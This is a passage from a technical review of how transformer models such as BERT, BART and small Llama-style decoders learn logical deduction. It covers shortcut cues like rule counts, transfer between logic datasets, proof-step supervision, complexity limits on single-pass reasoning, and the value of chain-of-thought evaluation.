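| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Each BERT was nearly perfect on questions from the program that generated its training questions and did badly on many from the other program. A model trained on both kinds scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new questions from the same mixture, but only 55.2% on questions from a slightly changed version of the labels-first program.

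The rules of logic are the same for all these questions, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This is convincing for the deeper questions. But the BERT trained on rules-first questions transferred well on shallow ones, scoring 96.0% at depth 3, so it may have learned to apply a few rules and relied on something else for questions that needed more. The case that the BERT trained on labels-first questions learned to apply rules is weaker, because it did better with six steps than with two, which would not happen if it applied rules one at a time.

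### Counting the rules

Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so questions with more rules are more often true. Among the rules-first questions, 49.9% of those with 38 rules were true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A program that answered "true" to every 80-rule question would therefore be right 92.7% of the time on those questions without reading the query.

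To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced set in which half the questions were true at every rule count up to 80. At depth 6, the BERT trained on the original rules-first questions scored 88.3% on the balanced set, down from 95.5%. Training on the balanced set raised depth-6 accuracy on labels-first questions from 57.3% to 68.1%. The number of rules therefore explains part of the failure on labels-first questions, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

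Other cues are just as easy to find. More facts make a query more likely to be true, and rules with more conditions make it less likely. Removing several cues at once soon becomes impractical. If a fraction $p$ of the questions with some feature are true, balancing them means keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. The program then has to generate

$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many questions as before. The cost rises steeply as cues combine:

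| Feature of the question | Share that are true | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, and rules of a certain average length | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| The same, and exactly 58 rules | 99.1% | 56 times as many |

These figures cover only one combination of values, and others may be worse. Nobody can list every cue in advance, either. Zhang and colleagues had balanced their questions by depth, measured backward from the query. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, point out that this leaves another cue, because most of the false questions in such a set are shallow when depth is measured forward from the facts.

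### Little transfer between logic tests

If fine-tuning on one set of logic questions teaches a model logic, the model should also do better on other sets. Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, tested this with the datasets FOLIO, LogicNLI, RuleTaker and SimpleLogic. People wrote the questions in FOLIO, while LogicNLI and RuleTaker combine templates with manual editing. Pirozelli and colleagues chose encoders because these models have access to the whole input and usually train on tasks similar to classification.

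Researchers fine-tuned 21 encoders, most of which did well on RuleTaker and SimpleLogic and less well on the other two datasets. They then froze the parameters of a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on one dataset and trained only a new classification head on each dataset in turn.

| Fine-tuned on | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic questions | 32.9% | 25.5% | 50.0% | 61.2% |
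| FOLIO | 55.1% | 27.3% | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| LogicNLI | 36.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| RuleTaker | 40.3% | 36.0% | 99.4% | 62.9% |
| SimpleLogic | 32.9% | 25.4% | 51.0% | 92.4% |
| Always the most common label | 35.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning on SimpleLogic barely helped on the other datasets. FOLIO and LogicNLI cover all the logic that SimpleLogic needs and more, but fine-tuning on them raised accuracy on SimpleLogic by less than two points. Even without any logic training, the model's vectors were enough for 61% accuracy on SimpleLogic, perhaps because they partly encode the text's length, which grows with the number of rules.

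Differences in style probably account for some of the poor transfer. SimpleLogic questions average 467 words and FOLIO questions 64, and a new head can use only what the frozen model puts into the classification token's vector. The experiment therefore does not rule out a logical skill that the model could reuse after further fine-tuning, but it gives no reason to treat a high score on one dataset as a measure of general logical ability.

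### Learning the end of the chain first

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, observed a shortcut emerging during training. Their task, LEGO, gives a model a shuffled chain of assignments such as

$$a=+1;\quad d=-c;\quad b=-a;\quad c=+b$$

and asks for the value of every variable. Following the chain gives $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$. But the last variable has a quicker solution. It is the only one that appears just once, and its value is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. Here there are two minus signs, so $d=1$.

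Zhang, Backurs and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT, a related encoder that shares parameters across layers, on chains of 12 variables. Both models started from random parameters and labeled all the variables in one pass. They learned the last variable before almost all the others, although it is the furthest from the starting value. Accuracy on that variable later dipped and then rose with the rest, as if the models had dropped the shortcut for a rule that worked on every variable. The researchers infer from this order of learning that the models counted minus signs, but they did not observe the counting directly.

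The shortcut made the models worse at generalizing. Models given labels for the first five variables and the last one did worse on the variables in between than models given labels for the first five alone. The shortcut also fails easily, because repeating the clause $b=-a$ changes the number of minus signs but not the answer. A pretrained BERT seemed to avoid the shortcut, so the risk depends on the model's starting weights as well as on the data.

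This shortcut does not depend on a correct prefix, unlike the Clever Hans shortcut in the path-star task, so shortcuts can form without teacher forcing.

### Training on proof steps

A label gives a model little reason to prefer a proof over a cue. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, tested whether writing out the proof would help. They added proofs to the SimpleLogic questions and trained two systems based on the encoder-decoder model BART. One writes the whole proof, followed by the label. The other works step by step:

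1. BART receives the facts, rules and query and writes down one rule that applies.
2. An ordinary program checks the rule and adds its conclusion to the facts. If the rule does not apply, BART has to try again.
3. BART receives the updated question. The process repeats until BART writes "True" because it has found the query among the facts, or "False" because no rule is left to apply.

Enström and colleagues also repeated the original BERT experiment. The table gives average accuracy over all depths.

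| Training questions | Test questions | BERT, label only | BART, whole proof | BART, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 98.5% | 84.5% | 99.99% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 84.7% | 75.2% | 99.99% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 98.6% | 93.9% | 99.98% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 75.0% | 80.6% | 99.87% |

The step-by-step system almost never gave a wrong label, whichever program generated the questions. The whole-proof system lost fewer points than BERT when the program changed, but it usually started from a lower score. Writing a proof before the label did not seem to stop it from using the rule count as a shortcut, since training on balanced questions raised its accuracy on labels-first questions from 75.2% to 83.2%.

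The step-by-step system probably succeeded because the number of rules doesn't help it name a rule that currently applies. It also had little exposure bias because the program adds only valid conclusions, so BART, unlike the whole-proof system, never has to continue from a false statement of its own. But BART seldom needed correcting, since fewer than 1% of its proofs contained any error, so the program probably helped mainly by keeping the list of facts up to date.

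Other differences make it hard to say how much each of these causes mattered. The whole-proof system learned proofs that work backward from the query, while the step-by-step system learned proofs that work forward from the facts, split into almost 4 million single steps. When trained on rules-first questions, the whole-proof system also got only 84% right at depth 0, where no rule is needed, so cues were not its only problem.

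These results favor working through intermediate steps over predicting only a label. They are weaker evidence for free text generation, because a program did the bookkeeping between steps. A classifier could also replace BART by choosing from the listed rules.

### How many steps fit in one pass

The hand-built BERT needs a layer for each reasoning step because a rule can use a conclusion only after an earlier layer has derived it. Suppose A is a fact and the rules are "A implies B" and "A and B imply C". The first reasoning layer can derive only B, and the next can then derive C. A longer question adds positions for the model to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

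Some deductions need fewer layers than steps. Vompa and Tammet describe how a model could combine rules before applying them to facts. If four rules lead from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, one round of combining gives "A implies C" and "C implies E", and a second gives "A implies E". A chain of $\delta$ steps takes about $\log_2\delta$ rounds this way. The LEGO experiments suggest that models find such shortcuts, because the number of layers they needed seemed to grow more slowly than the chain's length. But when rules have several conditions, the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially.

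Complexity theory makes the limit more precise. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can solve using gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority vote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Removing the causal mask adds no layers, so an encoder has the same limit.

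A chain of thought gets around the limit because each written token goes back in at the bottom of the network. The result of one pass can then travel through all the layers again. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for an input of length $n$:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
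| In proportion to $n$ | All regular languages, and at most the context-sensitive languages |
| Any power of $n$ | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The gains follow from the relation

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$$

For any task a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in about $t(n)$ steps, there is a transformer that can do it by writing about $t(n)$ tokens. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine. The proof assumes idealized attention that splits its weight equally among the tokens it selects, a causal mask that also hides the current token, and a slightly more general form of normalization than usual.

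The claim that a single pass is weaker also depends on unproved but widely accepted conjectures. For example, recognizing every regular language in one pass is impossible only if TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. Feng and colleagues (2023) had earlier relied on the same conjecture to show that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably cannot solve without one.

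Deduction from facts and rules like SimpleLogic's, with no limit on size, is one of the hardest problems in P. If P is larger than TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer all such questions in one pass, but one that writes out enough steps can. But SimpleLogic stops at six steps, which BERT's 12 layers can handle, so a lack of layers cannot explain why the trained BERT failed there. The theorems describe what a transformer could do with some choice of parameters, not what training will find.

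He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, use the one-pass limit to predict accuracy. In one of their tasks, a model receives a list of ways to rearrange five objects and must give their combined effect, one of 60 possibilities. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, a single pass can do no better than guess once the list is long enough. They trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements, with and without a chain that gives the running result after each rearrangement.

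The models that wrote a chain solved lists of every length. When He, Fan and colleagues erased the chain before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without a chain did well only on short lists, and adding layers increased the length they could handle. Replacing the chain with filler tokens did not help, because they add positions without carrying results from one pass to the next.

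### More layers instead of written steps

Vompa and Tammet asked how far extra layers can replace a chain of thought. Their models answered questions like those in SimpleLogic, either with a bare label or after a written proof. The models are Llama-style decoders, but with full attention within the question. A bare label is the first token they generate, so it takes a single pass.

They made three changes to training to discourage shortcuts:

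- They added a near-copy of each question with the opposite label and similar surface features. This reduced the correlation between rule count and label from 0.28 to 0.02.
- They removed the causal mask within the question, so that the order of the rules would matter less.
- They trained each model on both the bare label and the written proof, with a mask that kept the label from attending to the proof.

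All training questions came from the rules-first program and had a depth of at most 6. The table gives accuracy on labels-first questions, where the BERT trained on rules-first questions had failed.

| Layers | Depth 0–6, label only | Depth 0–6, written proof | Depth 7–12, label only | Depth 7–12, written proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
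| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

Up to the training depth, the deep models did as well with only a label as with a written proof. A single pass can therefore make these deductions, even on questions from an unfamiliar program. On deeper questions, the gap between the two narrowed from 24 points to 5. A gap also remained in most of the other tests with deeper questions, and Vompa and Tammet conclude that going beyond the training depth still requires a chain of thought. The exact figures are uncertain, since a 96-layer model did worse on the deeper questions than the 64-layer one.

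The models used their layers inefficiently. They needed 48 layers to stay within a point of the written proofs at every depth up to 6, while the hand-built BERT would need only 8.

Learning from written proofs mattered most. With eight layers and none of the three changes, label-only accuracy on questions up to depth 6 was 56.8%. Full attention alone did not change this, but in models that also learned from proofs, it raised accuracy from 66.3% to 81.0%. Without proofs, a model with 32 layers reached only 61.6%. The step-by-step supervision that helped BART can therefore also help a model that writes no steps at test time.

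These models were very small, with about 2 million parameters at eight layers. Each token also came with a marker showing whether it was a fact, a condition or a conclusion, so the models did not have to work this out from English sentences.

### Judging a text generator by its labels

A label-only test can greatly underestimate a model that normally writes out its reasoning. Vompa and Tammet also tested open models with about 30 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on labels-first questions fell to about 50% from depth 2 onward. With a chain of thought, Qwen3 stayed above 90% on both kinds of question. GPT-5 also reasoned at length when it scored almost perfectly in Roy and colleagues' test.

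Accuracy on mathematics problems also depends on the chain. When He, Fan and colleagues erased the chains produced by reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems. The models were trained to answer after a chain, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar situation rather than the missing computation.

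A label-only score can also be too high, as it was for BERT on questions from the same program as its training data. Testing the model on questions from another program is an easy check. A generator's answers need this check too, because a model can write a proof and still rely on cues, as the whole-proof version of BART did.

Bare labels contain no information about mistakes a model makes while writing. Vompa and Tammet sorted the errors in their models' proofs into conclusions that did not follow and conclusions that the models missed. A label-only test cannot measure how often a model makes such errors, whether it detects them, or whether one leads to another. It therefore can't measure exposure bias in a deployed generator, even if that generator is the model tested.

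The test is appropriate when the deployed system also outputs only a label, as a message filter does. It is useful too for studying what a model can compute in one pass, as Vompa and Tammet did by varying the number of layers.

For a generator, the most informative approach is to ask the same questions both ways. Suppose a model answers 1,000 true-or-false questions with these results:

| | Right after a chain of thought | Wrong after a chain of thought |
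|---|---|---|
| Right with a bare label | 620 | 40 |
| Wrong with a bare label | 280 | 60 |

The model scores 66% when it gives only a label and 90% when it writes a chain of thought first. In 40 cases, it was right with only a label but wrong after writing its reasoning. The model's own text may have caused these errors, or the right labels may have been lucky guesses. Random guessing would give the right label on about 50 of the 100 questions that the model got wrong with a chain of thought. Repeating each question with the rules in a different order would help separate lucky guesses from errors that the reasoning caused.
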